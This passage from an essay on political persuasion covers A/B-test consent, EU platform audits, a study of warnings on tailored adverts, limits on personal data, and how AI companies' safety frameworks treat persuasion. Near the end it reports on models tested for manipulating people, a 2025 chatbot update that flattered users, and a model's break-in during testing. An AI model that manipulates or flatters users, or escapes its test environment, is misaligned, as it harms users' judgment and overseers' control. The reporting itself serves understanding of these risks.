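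Requiring consent for every test would be strange, because a company could still change its homepage for all its users without permission but would need permission to try the change on half of them first. It would also learn only about the people who agreed to take part. The case for consent is much stronger when an experiment deceives people or tries to change their politics, as the secret trial on Reddit did.

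An audit could examine message testing more directly. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their systems create each year, including risks to elections and public debate. They must also pay for an independent audit. A platform's archive of A/B tests would be especially useful evidence, because it records what the company tried to increase and what happened when it succeeded. Auditors could ask which experiments measured harm, for whom and over how long.

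The results so far are poor. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Act has not made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming users and society. In Hungary, the monitors couldn't tell from Meta's public archive whether an advert had been removed or had expired.

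### Do warnings help?

Regulators often prefer disclosure to a ban because they think people who know about a persuasive technique can resist it. Carrella and colleagues tested this with a pop-up warning that an advert seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to the reader, probably because of microtargeting.

People who were unusually high or low in openness each saw 15 British political adverts. Ten matched the person's openness and five didn't. Five of the matching adverts came with the warning. The table shows how much more persuasive people rated the matching adverts on a five-point scale, and how much of that advantage the warning removed.

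| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching adverts | Reduction from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

On a simple average, the warning removed less than a quarter of the advantage, and only the last reduction was statistically significant (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues regard all three reductions as practically zero because they treat any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible. That margin is so generous relative to the advantage that, in the second study, a warning could have removed 85 percent of the advantage and still counted as having no effect. Their results show that the warning didn't cancel the advantage, but it may have reduced it somewhat.

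The studies also measured how persuasive people found the adverts, not whether their opinions changed, and compared adverts that matched people's personalities with adverts that didn't. Participants knew the information about their personality came from surveys they had taken, so they may have minded its use less than they would have minded secret profiling. Some may have read the warning as a sign that the advert suited them.

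The disclosures required by EU rules may be useful to journalists, rival parties and researchers even if recipients ignore them. An equivalent warning about message testing is hard to imagine, because telling people that an advert had outperformed nine others in a trial would sound like a recommendation.

### Restricting personal data if tailoring adds little

There are reasons to limit the use of personal data even if tailoring doesn't work. The app that supplied Cambridge Analytica scored millions of people who had never agreed to take part, which invaded their privacy before anyone saw an advert. Carrella and colleagues note that companies can infer things people usually keep private, such as their sexual orientation. Limits can also be defended on grounds of autonomy, because someone who looks for a voter's anxieties in order to exploit them treats that voter unfairly even if the attempt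 fails, and the voter can't object without knowing what the sender knows.

Better models could make tailoring more effective by extracting more from data that companies have already collected. A government that waits for proof of this before acting may be unable to get the data back. This is a good reason to limit collection and storage now, although better models may also write better generic messages, which limits on data would not affect.

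The case against such limits is that they miss the larger source of power. In the 2025 experiments, the best generic instructions added about five times as much to a conversation's effect as personal data did. A government that banned all tailoring would leave nearly all of the effect in place, and might believe it had dealt with the problem. Another objection is that the limits would hurt smaller campaigns. Kroeber-Riel argues that cheap digital adverts matter most to these campaigns, which makes sense even though Google has an interest in selling them.

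Restricting message testing would be worse. Honest campaigns also need to learn which of their arguments convince people, and researchers need the same experiments to measure harm. Rules could instead address what a sender optimizes for and what it says. Training a model only to change opinions does little to keep it accurate, so a law could require developers to score accuracy as well and to keep their test results for auditors. Such a rule would apply with or without personal data, but someone would have to decide which political claims are accurate, and few people would trust a government to do that during an election.

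### How AI companies treat persuasion

The largest AI companies publish frameworks listing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The companies disagree about whether persuasion should be on the list.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google would then release the model to outside users only after an internal review of its safeguards had found the remaining risk acceptable. The threshold concerns what a model can do to people, so it applies whether the model relies on generic arguments or personal data. Google also says it tries to test models with the kinds of additions others are likely to build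 around them, which ought to include a reward model that picks the most persuasive draft.

Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and society can defend itself. To measure the risk, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to a model explicitly told to manipulate them, a model not explicitly told to do so, or a control condition without AI. Researchers measure whether the model changes people's minds and how readily it manipulates them. If they report only averages, they could miss effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

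The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because the company thought the ability was not well enough understood. Anthropic's usage rules dealt with some of the risk instead. When the company relaxed its restrictions on political content in 2025, it kept its bans on voter targeting and on deceptive uses in elections.

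Persuasion was one of the original risk categories in OpenAI's framework, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns it to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Persuasion is clearly measurable. Most of its effect on opinions fades within months, but an election result that it has changed may stand for years.

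Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion is no longer even on the list of risks to research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The same article quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticizing the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose. Such training can make a model more persuasive.

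OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its reasons were a new model's hacking ability and another model's break-in during testing; neither involved persuasion.

These frameworks mostly cover what outsiders might do with a model, rather than what can happen when a company trains its own chatbot on its users' reactions. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered people. The category might well have missed the flattery anyway, because it dealt with a model's ability to change people's minds rather than a learned tendency to agree with them.
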